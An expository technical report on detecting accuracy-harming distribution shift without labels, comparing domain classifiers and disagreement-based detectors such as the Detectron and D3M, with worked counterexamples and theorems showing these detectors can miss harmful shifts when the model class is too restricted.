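# Detecting distribution shifts that harm accuracy when the detector's model class is restricted

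## What a shift detector can see without labels

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, for example chest X-rays into normal and abnormal. Developers fit it to examples whose correct categories, called labels, are known, and then use it on unlabelled inputs. If the new inputs differ from the examples, accuracy can fall without any visible change in the output. Researchers call this difference distribution shift and have built many procedures to detect it.

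The predictor, f, is the deployed classifier. Its developers chose it from a model class H, the set of functions their learning method could have returned, such as all linear classifiers or all neural networks of one design. Training inputs come from the source distribution P, and inputs met in use come from the deployment distribution Q. The true labelling rule g gives the correct label of every input, and E is the region of inputs where f and g differ. The predictor's error rate on P is therefore P(E), the probability that an input from P falls in E, and its error rate on Q is Q(E). A shift is harmful if Q(E) is larger than P(E), and benign otherwise.

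The class H may not contain g, in which case statisticians call H misspecified. For example, a bank may fit a linear score to a pattern of fraud that no linear score can describe. The score can still do well on P if the payments it gets wrong are rare there.

### Why the labels are missing

If labels from Q arrived promptly, monitoring would mostly mean counting mistakes, but in many fields they take too long. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) puts the wait at days or weeks for card fraud, which banks learn about when customers complain, and at months or years for clinical outcomes. Labels can also be expensive because many need an expert's time, as *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) points out. One of that paper's test cases is a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will die within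 14 days, so the label isn't available on the day of the prediction.

Some labels never arrive. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of research and industry practice, describes labels that "arrive late, never, or are removed by corrective action", and counts 15 sources that report the problem. A doctor who treats a patient because of an alert may prevent the outcome that would have shown whether the alert was right. *Validation is not enough*, a study of clinical AI after deployment, likewise lists use of the system itself among the things that distort outcome labels. Automation can also remove existing checks. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* notes that once software reports normal scans on its own, hospitals lose the audits that compare radiologists' readings. The article sensibly suggests having radiologists read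 a random sample of those scans anyway, though this costs money.

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulates how late labels delay an alarm that fires when precision, the share of positive predictions that are right, drops by more than 5 per cent. With instant labels, the alarm fired soon after the decline began. With labels a week late, it lagged by several steps. With labels a month late, it never fired, but the simulation ran for only 20 steps and a month took up 18 of them, so the alarm had almost no chance. Even so, an operator who waits a month for labels will make bad decisions for that month before the alarm can fire.

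### Which changes leave a trace in the inputs

After deployment, the inputs may change while the correct label for each input stays the same, which is called covariate shift. Or the labelling rule may change, so that, for example, an input that used to be harmless now indicates fraud.

A monitor without labels cannot detect a shift that changes only the rule linking inputs to labels. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) gives a short argument for this. Everything the monitor calculates is a function of the inputs, even if it uses the predictor's answers and confidence scores, since those are functions of the inputs too. If the distribution of inputs stays the same, the distribution of the monitor's results stays the same too, even if the labels have changed.

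Solozobov injected changes into a public set of about 590,000 card transactions. A monitor that combined several label-free signals detected the covariate shifts in every monitoring window but missed the rule changes that left the inputs alone. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* tested two domains, and in both, a change in the rule alone moved none of the monitored signals in any window. No other label-free statistic would have detected these rule changes, because the inputs stayed the same.

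If a hospital starts to admit more sick patients, the mix of labels changes, but the inputs usually change too, and a monitor can detect that change without labels. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) therefore goes slightly too far in concluding that covariate shift is the only kind of shift anyone can identify without labels. But the inputs alone are not enough to establish that the rule relating inputs to labels has stayed fixed, so detectors of harmful covariate shift have to assume that it has.

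### Shift without harm

Even when the labelling rule stays fixed, a change in the inputs need not reduce accuracy. A standard measure of the size of a shift is the total variation distance (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The loss of accuracy is Q(E) − P(E), where E is the event that the input falls where the predictor is wrong. Because this is the difference for a single event, it can't exceed TV, and it can be far smaller. For example, a large shift that only moves inputs among cases the predictor gets right doesn't change accuracy.

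In *Identifying and Characterizing High Dimensional Covariate Shift with Learning Models*, Ginsberg (2023) trained a simple neural network to read MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, and then blacked out a patch of five by five pixels in each corner of the test images. Accuracy on 10,000 unseen images fell from 98.48 per cent to 98.09 per cent. The network had probably learned to ignore the corners because the digits sit in the middle.

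Statisticians use hypothesis tests to decide questions such as whether inputs have changed. Suppose, as a simpler example, that a coin lands heads 60 times in 100 tosses. The null hypothesis is that the coin is fair, and a fair coin gives 60 or more heads about 2.8 per cent of the time. A tester who decided beforehand to reject the null hypothesis whenever that figure falls below 5 per cent will reject it here. This rule wrongly rejects a fair coin at most 5 per cent of the time, which is its false alarm rate. Power is the share of biased coins that the test detects. For a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time, Ginsberg calculates a power of only 0.46 from 100 tosses, with a 5 per cent false alarm rate split between bias towards heads and bias towards tails. More tosses would raise the power.

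For the digits, the null hypothesis was that P and Q are the same. Ginsberg reduced each image to its mean brightness and compared ten ordinary images with ten blacked-out ones. The test had a power of 0.981, so it detected the shift almost every time, even though the shift lowered the network's accuracy by only 0.39 percentage points. The thesis reports a false alarm rate of zero, but no working test can have a rate of exactly zero, so it was presumably too small to register.

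That small loss may well be real, since it is about twice its standard error if we treat the two accuracy figures as independent. If any loss counts as harm, then the black corners were harmful. But few people would take a digit reader out of service over so small a loss, so whoever runs a monitor has to decide how much loss justifies an alarm.

As Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) point out in *When to Trust a PFN*, a test that only compares inputs reacts to benign shifts as well as harmful ones. Alarms over benign shifts are statistically correct, because P and Q do differ, but they can still lead someone to investigate needlessly or pay to retrain a model that was working.

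### Domain classifiers

Mean brightness happens to work for black corners, but a monitor needs a method that works when nobody knows in advance what will change. A popular approach is to let a learning algorithm find the difference. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) describe the procedure in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*. It takes equal numbers of source and deployment inputs, marks each source input with a 0 and each deployment input with a 1, shuffles them, and sets half aside. It then trains a model, called the domain classifier, on the other half to tell the two groups apart, and measures the model's accuracy on the half set aside.

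If P and Q are the same, the domain classifier can only guess, and its score is distributed like the number of heads in a series of fair coin flips. At a 5 per cent false alarm rate, it must get at least 32 out of 50 right, or 527 out of 1,000, to count as better than chance. The smaller the batch, the larger the shift must be for the classifier to detect it. Splitting the data makes small batches even smaller, which is a problem when an operator wants a result after a few dozen patients.

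The domain classifier has its own model class, which the operator can choose independently of H. Lopez-Paz and Oquab note that a simple class misses nonlinear differences between P and Q, while a flexible class needs more training data, which leaves less for the test.

The procedure also never uses the predictor f, so it cannot distinguish black corners from a change that ruins the predictions. *Failing Loudly*, by Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, suggests following up a detected shift by getting correct labels for the inputs that the domain classifier most confidently assigns to Q, then checking the predictor's accuracy on them. This is a good use of a small labelling budget, but it doesn't help an operator who can't get any labels.

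### Disagreement detectors

Another family of detectors starts from the predictor. Suppose that several models fit the training data equally well and then give different answers on the new inputs. They can't all be right, and the training data offer no grounds for preferring the predictor's answer to the others. A disagreement detector goes looking for such models. The Detectron, the method that Ginsberg and colleagues proposed, set the pattern, which in outline is this:

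1. Take a batch of unlabelled inputs from Q. Train a new model, the critic, to give the right labels on the source data and to contradict the predictor on the batch. Accuracy on the source data comes first.
2. Record the disagreement rate, the share of the batch on which critic and predictor differ.
3. Repeat the exercise many times with fresh source inputs in place of the batch from Q.
4. Raise the alarm if the rate on Q exceeds, say, 95 per cent of the rates from those rehearsals.

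The rehearsals are essential because a flexible model can memorise a handful of exceptions anywhere. Some disagreement therefore appears even when nothing has changed, and only disagreement beyond that level is evidence of a shift. D3M, a later variant that Nguyen and colleagues introduced in 2025, draws alternative models from a distribution learned in advance instead of training critics on the spot. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025), a paper on how best to train critics, still tests for shift by comparing disagreement on Q with the rate expected on P.

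Ginsberg and colleagues define the critic as a model from the same class as the predictor, trained by the same algorithm, because they want the alarm to depend on the errors this kind of model could make. Every model class and learning algorithm has biases, such as a network's tendency to classify an object the same way wherever it appears in the image, and these biases help a model generalize somewhat beyond its training data. In one of their experiments, a network trained on digits rotated by 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80 degrees did almost equally well at every tested angle from −5 to 85. A critic with the same biases should have difficulty disagreeing with the predictor about a digit rotated by 85 degrees while still classifying the training digits correctly. The disagreement rate then stays low, and the detector does not flag the harmless rotation.

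This is more an intuition than a guarantee, because a network that can detect black corners could, in principle, learn to change its answers whenever they appear. Ginsberg acknowledges that for models of large enough capacity, training critics to disagree is equivalent to training a domain classifier unless the critics are constrained. So the restriction on the critic makes the detector selective, and if it is loosened far enough, the detector will flag black corners again.

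The restriction also changes what "harmful" means. Ginsberg formally defines a covariate shift as harmful if the class contains two or more models that are accurate on P and more likely to disagree with one another on Q than on P. This definition uses the true labelling rule g only through the labels on P, and it uses disagreement within the class in place of error on Q.

The substitution is reasonable when the true rule g belongs to H, because g is then a possible critic. It is right on all the source data and disagrees with the predictor on Q exactly where the predictor is wrong, so a thorough enough search of H should find at least that much disagreement. This argument fails if g is outside H, because every model in H that fits the source data might make the same mistake on Q, in which case no critic would disagree with the predictor there.

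Ginsberg and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss harmful shifts if the predictor comes from too simple a class, and they call this limitation unavoidable. They add that such a predictor will often do badly on the source data too, so few people would deploy it. That is some reassurance, but it depends on the class failing on the source data, where developers can see it. A class could be good enough for P even though no model in it can express what goes wrong on Q.

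## Three small examples of a detector that misses a harmful shift

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan use a drawing, which also appears in Ginsberg's thesis, to show how much a disagreement detector depends on its model class. The inputs are points on a plane, and the true boundary between the two categories is a quadratic curve. Two batches of shifted inputs lie beyond the training points, a green one close by and an orange one further off. Each of the three panels uses critics from a different model class.

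In the first panel, the critics are straight lines. All lines that fit the training points agree on both shifted batches, so a disagreement detector would flag neither. In the second panel, the critics are quadratic curves, and those that fit the training points agree on the green batch but differ on the orange one. In the third panel, the critics are polynomials of degree three or more, which are flexible enough to disagree even on the green batch.

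The second panel shows the method working as intended. The green batch represents inputs that have changed but that a model of this kind still handles well, and the detector flags only the orange batch. This works because the critics come from the same class as the true boundary, but an operator usually cannot know which class that is. According to the caption in the thesis, an expert who believed the true boundary to be a straight line would not worry about the shift. That is reasonable if the expert is right, but an expert who is wrong would be equally unworried, and the lack of a warning from the detector would seem to confirm the mistake.

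The thesis refers readers to an appendix for examples of this weakness and ways to reduce it, but the appendix covers the opposite problem, in which critics are so flexible that with enough training they disagree with the predictor on almost every input, shifted or not. Ginsberg suggests stopping the training when critics disagree with the predictor on about half of ordinary inputs. This limits a critic that can fit anything, but it doesn't help one restricted to a straight line.

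The remaining reply, from the conference paper, is that overly simple models often do badly on P too and so are seldom deployed. The three examples below test this reply and the alternatives to a disagreement detector. They were constructed for this report and are small enough to check by hand.

### Example A: a threshold with a perfect record

Suppose each input is a single number x.

- The source distribution P is uniform between −1 and 1.
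- The true label is 1 for x between 0 and 2, and 0 everywhere else.
- The class H contains the threshold rules, which predict one label below some cut and the other label above it.
- The predictor f predicts 1 from 0 upward.
- The deployment distribution Q is uniform between 1 and 3.

For instance, x might be soil moisture and the label 1 might mean that a crop thrives. Too little or too much water harms the crop. If the training data come from a dry year, a model that treats wetter soil as better makes no mistakes on them, but in a wet year it will wrongly predict that the crop thrives in soil that is too wet.

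The accuracy of f falls from 100 per cent on P to 50 per cent on Q, where f is wrong about the half of the inputs that are above 2.

To detect this shift, a disagreement detector needs a critic, here a threshold rule, that is accurate on P and contradicts f on Q. Suppose critics may have an error rate of up to 5 per cent on P. A rule that predicts 1 from c upward is wrong on the inputs between 0 and c, which make up |c|/2 of P when c is inside the source range. So c must lie within 0.1 of zero. Rules that predict 1 below the cut are excluded because they get at least half of P wrong. All of Q lies above 1, where every permitted critic predicts 1, as f does, so the disagreement rate on Q is zero at any batch size.

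Relaxing the 5 per cent limit doesn't help either. Any threshold rule that beats a coin flip on P has its cut between −1 and 1, so it agrees with f on essentially all of Q. In the rehearsals on fresh source inputs, by contrast, critics can move the cut slightly and disagree with f on a few inputs near zero, so the detector is less likely to raise an alarm on Q than on P.

Nguyen and colleagues describe how, in general, a model's behaviour in one region can determine its behaviour in another when the class is simple. Their theory assumes that the true rule belongs to H, which justifies being certain about the second region. That assumption fails here because the true rule is an interval, which no single threshold can express.

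So the reply fails in this case. The class is too simple for the task, yet f makes no errors on P, and any sensible developer would deploy it. The example also works if P contains a few of the problem inputs. Suppose 2 per cent of source inputs came from between 2 and 3, with the rest as before. Then f would have an error rate of 2 per cent on P, which many developers would accept, and the critics with at most 5 per cent error would still have their cuts close to zero and agree with f on all of Q. Ginsberg and colleagues say only that overly simple models will "often" do badly on P, and one example can't refute that. But the example does show that good accuracy on P is no evidence that the class is adequate for Q, because accuracy on P only measures how well the class does where P has inputs.

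A domain classifier from the same class H can easily detect this shift, because a threshold at 1 separates P from Q perfectly. A trained threshold should classify nearly all the held-out inputs correctly, far more than an alarm requires.

Another possible remedy, suggested by the drawing, is a richer class of critics. Suppose each critic is an interval, which predicts 1 between two cuts and 0 outside them. The upper cut can be infinite, so the class includes f. The interval from 0 to 1 is correct on all of P and predicts 0 on all of Q, so it disagrees with f on all of Q and the detector raises the alarm.

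It also raises false alarms. Let Q be uniform between 1 and 2 instead. The true label there is always 1 and f always predicts 1, so accuracy stays at 100 per cent. But the interval from 0 to 1 still fits P perfectly and gives the opposite label to f on all of Q. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) includes a drawing of the same kind of failure. Its predictor is a perfect classifier, and the inputs move to the right but stay on the correct side of the boundary. A critic that fits the training data still labels them differently from the predictor.

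A class between these two avoids both errors. Suppose every critic must be an interval at least 2 units long. The critics that make no errors on P start at 0 and end at 2 or later, so on the first version of Q they can contradict f only above 2, where f is wrong. On the second version they can't contradict f at all. The table gives the largest share of Q on which a critic can contradict f while making no errors on P.

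| Class of the critics | Q from 1 to 3 (f wrong on 50%) | Q from 1 to 2 (f never wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 0% | 0% |
| Intervals at least 2 long | 50% | 0% |
| All intervals | 100% | 100% |

The middle row matches the real error rates exactly, though with a 5 per cent error allowance on P the critics could disagree with f on up to 10 per cent of the benign Q. But nothing in the source data favours the middle row's class over the other two. P ends at 1, so it can't show whether the true interval ends at 1, at 2 or never. An operator would have to know from elsewhere, perhaps from an agronomist, that crops tolerate a wide range of moisture.

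The thesis formally defines harm in terms of disagreement within the class, so what counts as harmful also changes with the class in the same way. By this definition, neither version of Q is harmful when the class is thresholds, and both are harmful when the class is all intervals, although only one of them reduces accuracy.

Part of the failure comes from requiring critics to be accurate on P. Rosenfeld and Garg drop that requirement in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023). They look for the critic with the largest disagreement discrepancy, which is its rate of disagreement with the predictor on Q minus its rate on P. In Example A, a threshold at 3 predicts 0 almost everywhere. It disagrees with f on all of Q and on half of P, so its discrepancy is 50 percentage points, which happens to equal the true loss of accuracy. But the same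 threshold also has a discrepancy of 50 points on the benign Q. The discrepancy reflects only that f now predicts 1 every time instead of half the time, which an operator could learn by counting f's outputs.

### Example B: a shift that the domain classifier misses

A domain classifier can also miss a harmful shift if its model class is too simple, so using domain classifiers and accepting some false alarms, as Example A might suggest, is not always enough.

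Each input has two features, x1 and x2, each uniform between −1 and 1. On P the two always have the same sign, and on Q they always have opposite signs. Their absolute values are independent. The true label is 1 when x1 is positive and 0 when it is negative. The class H contains all threshold rules on a single feature. The predictor f uses the wrong feature and predicts 1 when x2 is positive.

A rough real-world example is a program that sorts photographs of cows and camels by the ground the animals stand on. In the training photographs, all the cows stand on grass and all the camels on sand. In the new photographs, all the cows stand on sand and all the camels on grass, but half of the photographs still show cows and half still show grass.

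Because the signs match on P, f makes no errors there. On Q it is wrong every time.

A domain classifier from H can use x1 or x2, but not both. Each feature has the same distribution on P as on Q, so any single threshold puts equal shares of P and Q on each side, and the classifier's accuracy at telling them apart is exactly 50 per cent. More data will not improve it. Yet P and Q don't overlap, so their total variation distance is 1.

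The disagreement detector can detect this shift using the same class. The rule that predicts 1 when x1 is positive belongs to H, makes no errors on P, and disagrees with f on every input from Q, so a batch of ten would be plenty. If only 30 per cent of the new inputs had opposite signs, f would be wrong on those inputs and this rule would disagree with it on all of them, but the domain classifier would still do no better than chance.

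In this example the true rule is in H, so the detector can use it as a critic. But the alarm doesn't establish which of the two rules is wrong. If f had used x1, it would have been right on all of Q. A critic using x2 would still have fit P perfectly and contradicted f on every new input, so the detector would have raised the same alarm with the same 100 per cent disagreement. If the operator knew that one of the two rules was correct, a single label from Q would show which one, since the rules differ on every input there.

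The domain classifier's failure is easier to fix than the disagreement detector's failure in Example A, because the operator can choose a domain classifier that combines features. A rule that checks whether x1 and x2 have the same sign separates P from Q perfectly.

Real data can look somewhat like this. Ginsberg trained a small neural network to recognise heart disease in patients from Cleveland and Hungary, and tested it on patients from Switzerland and Long Beach. Plotted one at a time, the nine features look similarly distributed in the two groups. But the network's AUC, which is the chance that it scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, fell from 0.85 to 0.42, slightly worse than guessing. New combinations of features may explain part of the fall. The relation between the features and the disease may also have differed between the groups, which the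 plots would not show. A domain classifier made of boosted decision trees, which combine features, detected the shift in 98 per cent of trials with 50 patients.

### Example C: a shift that both detectors miss

When the model class is restricted, running the two detectors side by side may not cover both weaknesses.

Suppose there are three features, x1, x2 and x3, each uniform between −1 and 1, with x1 independent of the other two. On P, x2 and x3 always have the same sign, and on Q they always have opposite signs. The predictor f predicts 1 when x1 is positive and 0 otherwise. The true label matches f's prediction when x2 and x3 have the same sign and is the opposite when they don't.

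An instrument might have two switches that reverse the sign of its reading when they don't match. The switches always matched in the training data, so nobody had a reason to include them in the model.

Once again f is right on all of P and wrong on all of Q. We first restrict the detectors to the class from Example B, single thresholds on one feature. A domain classifier from this class does no better than chance, because each feature has the same distribution on P as on Q. A critic with a low error rate on P must threshold x1 near zero, because the other two features are unrelated to the label on P and a rule based on either would be wrong half the time. Since x1 has the same distribution on P and Q, such a critic disagrees with f equally rarely on both. Neither detector therefore has any power beyond its false alarm rate.

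Decision trees show how much richer the class must be. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions, each about whether one feature exceeds a cutoff. Its depth is the largest number of questions on any path through it, so a single threshold is a tree of depth 1.

A decision tree of depth 2 is enough to separate P from Q. It checks whether x2 is positive, then whether x3 is positive, and outputs P if the answers match and Q if they differ.

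But a critic limited to trees of depth 2 misses the shift, because every such tree disagrees with f exactly as often on Q as on P, wherever its cuts are.

- If it concerns x1, there is only one question left on each path. The tree's answer then depends on x1 and at most one of the other two features. Each of those pairs has the same joint distribution on P as on Q, so the rate of disagreement with f is the same too.
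- If it concerns x2, the tree splits the inputs into two groups, and each group contains the same share of P as of Q. In a group where the next question concerns x1 or x2, the answer again depends only on a pair whose distribution hasn't changed. In a group where the next question concerns x3, the tree never uses x1. Its answers there are unrelated to f's, so it contradicts f half the time on both P and Q.
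- If it concerns x3, the same argument applies with x2 and x3 exchanged.

With a third question, a critic can check whether x2 and x3 differ and then use x1 according to the result. This tree is the true labelling rule. It makes no errors on P and disagrees with f on all of Q.

The extra question is needed because the critic must both recognise inputs from Q, as a domain classifier does, and reproduce f's answers on P. Any rule that separates P from Q perfectly can be turned into a perfect critic by keeping f's answer on the P side and reversing it on the Q side. If the critic's class contains this combined rule, the disagreement detector is as sensitive as the domain classifier and as likely to flag benign shifts.

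The combined rule is usually more complicated than the rule that separates the domains. In Example A, the separating rule is a threshold and the combined rule is an interval. In Example B, however, the separating rule depends on both features, while the combined rule depends only on the sign of x1. So a model class that is adequate for one detector may not be adequate for the other.

Training may also fail to find the right rule even when the class contains it. Common tree-building algorithms add one question at a time, choosing whichever helps most on its own. In Example C, no single question helps to tell P from Q, so this criterion doesn't favor starting with x2 or x3, and the algorithm may find the right tree only by luck.

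Example C also defeats the method of Rosenfeld and Garg, which Example A didn't. Their method uses the largest discrepancy that a critic achieves to put an upper limit on the predictor's error on Q. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* explains that this relies on the best critic having a discrepancy at least as large as that of the true labelling rule. In Example C, the largest discrepancy among trees of depth 2 is zero, while the true rule's is 100 percentage points. The method would therefore give an upper limit of zero, plus a margin for sampling error, even though f is wrong on every input from Q.

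Rosenfeld and Garg reasonably expect better results in practice. The critic is trained to disagree with the predictor as much as it can on Q, and the true labels were not chosen with that aim, so the critic should normally disagree with the predictor more than the true labels do. But this training doesn't help if the class is too restricted for the critic to disagree that much. Their critics also come from a much richer class than small trees. They use linear rules on features computed by a deep neural network, and they cite evidence that this class may contain functions very close to the true labelling rule.

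Whether it does depends on the features. In Example C, a linear rule would be enough if one of the features were x1 with its sign reversed whenever x2 and x3 disagree. Training a network only on P doesn't reward computing that feature instead of x1, because the two are identical on P. A network first trained on broader data, including some mismatched switches, might already compute it.

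## Theorems on detectors that look for disagreement inside the predictor's class

The disagreement detector caught the shift in Example B, where the true rule belonged to H, and missed the shifts in Examples A and C, where it didn't. A few short theorems show how far this pattern extends.

All of them use the disagreement discrepancy, which came up in Example A. For any function h, write it as

Δ(h) = Q(h ≠ f) − P(h ≠ f)

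The true rule g disagrees with f exactly where f is wrong, so Δ(g) = Q(E) − P(E), which is the accuracy that f loses. Calculating Δ(g) requires labels from Q. An operator can instead estimate Δ(h) for models h that a computer can train, and the theorems concern when those estimates are informative about Δ(g).

### A witness for every loss of accuracy

Let ε be an upper bound on f's error rate on P. The simplest choice is f's error rate itself. Let H_p be the set of models in H whose error rate on P is at most ε. A disagreement detector may use only these models as critics.

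Suppose that g belongs to H and that f loses accuracy on Q. Then H_p contains a critic that exposes the loss, and the proof takes two lines:

1. The true rule g makes no errors on P, so it belongs to H_p.
2. Δ(g) equals the loss of accuracy, which is positive, so g contradicts f more often on Q than on P.

So g itself is a witness for every loss of accuracy. The detector doesn't have to find g, because a thorough search of H_p for the largest discrepancy will find one at least as large as the true loss.

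Ginsberg and colleagues built the Detectron on PQ learning, a theory that Goldwasser and colleagues published in 2020. The PQ learning algorithm trains critics in much the same way, and it does not classify any input on which a critic disagrees with the predictor. Given enough data, this probably keeps both errors on Q and refusals on P rare, whatever P and Q are. The guarantee requires the true rule to be in the class, again because that rule has to be available as a critic.

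Only the first line of the proof uses the assumption that g is in H. If g is outside H, it still contradicts f more often on Q than on P, but no detector that searches H can use it. Another model may serve instead if it resembles g closely enough on both distributions. For any h,

Δ(h) ≥ Δ(g) − [P(h ≠ g) + Q(h ≠ g)]

because h and g can only differ in how they compare with f on inputs where h and g themselves differ. So if some model in H_p has error rates on P and Q that add up to less than the accuracy lost, that model is a witness. This version of the argument tolerates a class that is slightly wrong.

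*ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) defines λ as the smallest sum of error rates on P and Q that any model in H achieves. For the thresholds of Example A, λ is 1/2, because the predictor makes no errors on P and 50 per cent on Q, and no other threshold does better. The loss of accuracy is also 1/2, so the inequality guarantees only that the discrepancy is at least zero, which is trivial. In Example C, with single thresholds, λ and the loss of accuracy are both 1, so the bound is again zero.

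An operator can't calculate λ because it depends on labels from Q. Mishra and Liu include λ in their general bound, then set it to zero, arguing that the labelling rule is usually the same in both domains. A shared rule doesn't guarantee that λ is zero. They define λ using the best model in H, so some model in H must also match the rule on both distributions. In Example A, λ is 1/2 even though the rule never changes.

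Ginsberg and colleagues also prove a theorem in the other direction, from disagreement to shift, and it needs no assumption about g. Take a critic and compare it with f on n new inputs from P and n new inputs from Q. If P and Q are the same, either count of disagreements is equally likely to be the larger, and the two are sometimes tied. The chance that the count on Q is larger therefore can't exceed

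½ · [1 − C(2n, n) / 4ⁿ]

where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n things from 2n. For ten inputs this is 41.2 per cent. If the true chance is higher, P and Q must differ. But the theorem establishes only that the inputs have changed. It doesn't establish that f has become less accurate.

### How D3M's theory measures a shift

Nguyen and colleagues go further and try to characterise harm by analysing an idealised version of D3M for problems with two labels. They call a loss of accuracy post-deployment deterioration. It can't be observed without labels, so they replace it with a disagreement-based version, which occurs when some model in H_p has a positive discrepancy. They measure its size by ξ (xi), the largest discrepancy of any model in H_p. The predictor belongs to H_p and has a discrepancy of zero, so ξ is never negative.

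They then relate ξ to the total variation distance:

ξ = TV − 2η

The quantity η (eta) measures how badly H_p does at the following task. An input comes from P or Q with equal probability, and a function h is right if it agrees with f on an input from P or disagrees with f on an input from Q. This is equivalent to domain classification, with a guess of "Q" when h and f differ and "P" when they agree.

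The identity follows in a few steps:

- The error rate of h at this task is half of P(h ≠ f) plus half of Q(h = f), which comes to ½(1 − Δ(h)).
- The best model in H_p has the largest discrepancy, ξ, so its error rate is ½(1 − ξ).
- The best of all functions, called the Bayes-optimal rule, contradicts f exactly where Q is denser than P. Its discrepancy is TV, so its error rate is ½(1 − TV).
- By definition, η is the difference between these two error rates, ½(TV − ξ). Rearranging gives the identity.

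η is the accuracy in telling P from Q that an operator loses by relying on comparisons between f and the accurate models in H.

In Example A, P and Q don't overlap, so TV is 1 and the Bayes-optimal rule makes no errors on the task. If H contains only thresholds, the only model with no errors on P is f. Since f can't disagree with itself, it is wrong on the task for every input from Q, and its error rate is 1/2. This gives η = 1/2 and ξ = 0. If H contains all intervals, the interval from 0 to 1 makes no errors on the task, so η = 0 and ξ = 1. If H contains only intervals at least 2 units long, η = 1/4 and ξ = 1/2.

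With the class of all intervals, the benign Q gives the same two values, because the only correct labels that affect η are those on P, which enter through H_p.

### The guarantees on false alarms and power

The idealised D3M follows the Detectron's outline, with batches of m inputs. For each batch, from P or Q, it finds the model in H_p that disagrees with f on the most inputs. It raises an alarm if the disagreement rate on Q exceeds the 1 − α quantile of the rates on earlier batches from P, so α is the target false alarm rate.

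The guarantees also depend on the VC dimension of each class, a measure of flexibility equal to the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. H has VC dimension d, and H_p has VC dimension d_p, which can be much smaller than d because H_p excludes inaccurate models.

If no model in H_p has a positive discrepancy, the false alarm rate is at most α plus a term of the order of

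exp(d − n·r²)

where n is the number of labelled training examples and r is a safety margin. This extra term covers the risk that a model looks accurate enough on the training data but doesn't belong in H_p. The bound holds for any m, so small batches don't raise the false alarm rate. Large batches can push it below α if every model in H_p disagrees with f strictly less on Q than the maximum on P.

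To create the margin, the search considers only models with a training error rate of at most ε − r, so r can't exceed ε. The extra term is small only if n is well above d/r², and therefore well above d/ε². If d is 10, ignoring constants, n must exceed 4,000 when ε is 5 per cent and 100,000 when ε is 1 per cent. If f makes no errors on P, as in Example A, the operator must still set ε above zero, f's own error rate, for the guarantee to be meaningful. Sharper bounds for small error rates would probably soften this requirement, but the published theorems use simpler ones.

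For power, suppose the operator wants to miss at most a share β of the shifts, apart from the same small extra term. If ξ is greater than 2ε, it's enough for the number of deployment inputs m to be of the order of

[√(d_p + ln(1/α)) + √(d_p + ln(1/β))]² / (ξ − 2ε)²

The theorem doesn't give the constant, so an operator can't use the formula to calculate how many patients to wait for. The formula does show how m grows as ξ shrinks. If ε is 5 per cent, detecting a ξ of 0.2 takes 16 times as many inputs as detecting a ξ of 0.5.

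We can infer little from a class's VC dimension about whether the class can express a given failure. The class of intervals and the class of thresholds that may point either way both have a VC dimension of 2, but in Example A, ξ is 1 for intervals and 0 for thresholds. More deployment inputs would help a detector that uses intervals, but not one that uses thresholds.

#### A harmful shift that the test misses even though g is in H

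The formula contains ξ − 2ε because the test compares the largest disagreement rate on Q with the largest disagreement rate on P, rather than measuring ξ directly, and different models may produce these two maxima. Any two models with error rates of at most ε on P can disagree on at most 2ε of P, so if ξ is above 2ε, the maximum on Q must be larger. Below 2ε, the test may fail, and Nguyen and colleagues treat this case as a second regime.

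It can happen even when the true rule is a threshold and H contains all thresholds. Let P be uniform between −1 and 1, and let the true label be 1 from 0 upward. The predictor's cutoff is too high, at 0.2, so it is wrong on 10 per cent of P. With ε at 10 per cent, H_p contains the rules that predict 1 from c upward, for any c between −0.2 and 0.2.

Now let 15 per cent of Q be spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.2, and let the rest lie above 1. The predictor is wrong on 15 per cent of Q, so its accuracy falls by 5 percentage points. A critic with its cut at 0.1 disagrees with the predictor on 15 per cent of Q and 5 per cent of P, so ξ is 10 percentage points. But a critic with its cut at −0.2 disagrees with the predictor on 20 per cent of P, and no critic in H_p disagrees with it on more than 15 per cent of Q. The test compares 15 with 20 and does not raise an alarm.

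According to the theorem, power in this regime is only of the order of α, so the detector flags a harmful shift about as rarely as it raises a false alarm. The proof compares upper bounds on two probabilities, which doesn't quite establish how the probabilities themselves compare. But the conclusion is easy to confirm for large batches. In the example, the observed maxima settle near 15 and 20 per cent, so the chance of an alarm falls towards zero as m grows. Raising α would recover some power but also cause more false alarms.

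Nguyen and colleagues recommend training the predictor better, because a smaller ε limits how much critics can disagree on P. If every model in H_p makes no errors on P, the maximum on P is zero and this regime disappears. An alternative is to look for the single critic with the largest discrepancy instead of comparing two separate maxima. In this example, that would find the 10 points.

The working version of D3M differs from the idealised one in ways that affect the guarantees. It samples models from a learned distribution over the last layer of a neural network instead of searching H_p, and some of these models may be too inaccurate to belong in H_p. To get more variety, it also draws each label at random according to each sampled model's probabilities instead of taking the most likely label, so the labels for a batch need not match any single function in H. The theorems are therefore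 better read as explaining the idea behind D3M than as guaranteeing how the software behaves.

### When silence counts as correct

The guarantees use "deteriorating shift" in the formal sense, which refers to disagreement within the class, as does the definition of harm in Ginsberg's thesis. When the class consists of thresholds, the harmful shift in Example A is therefore non-deteriorating, and a detector that does not flag it behaves as the theory requires.

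The proof of the false alarm guarantee doesn't use the assumption that g is in H, so the guarantee still holds here. With ε set at 5 per cent and enough training data, it limits the chance of an alarm on this shift to about α. So when the class is misspecified, the guarantee can imply that the detector will probably miss a harmful shift.

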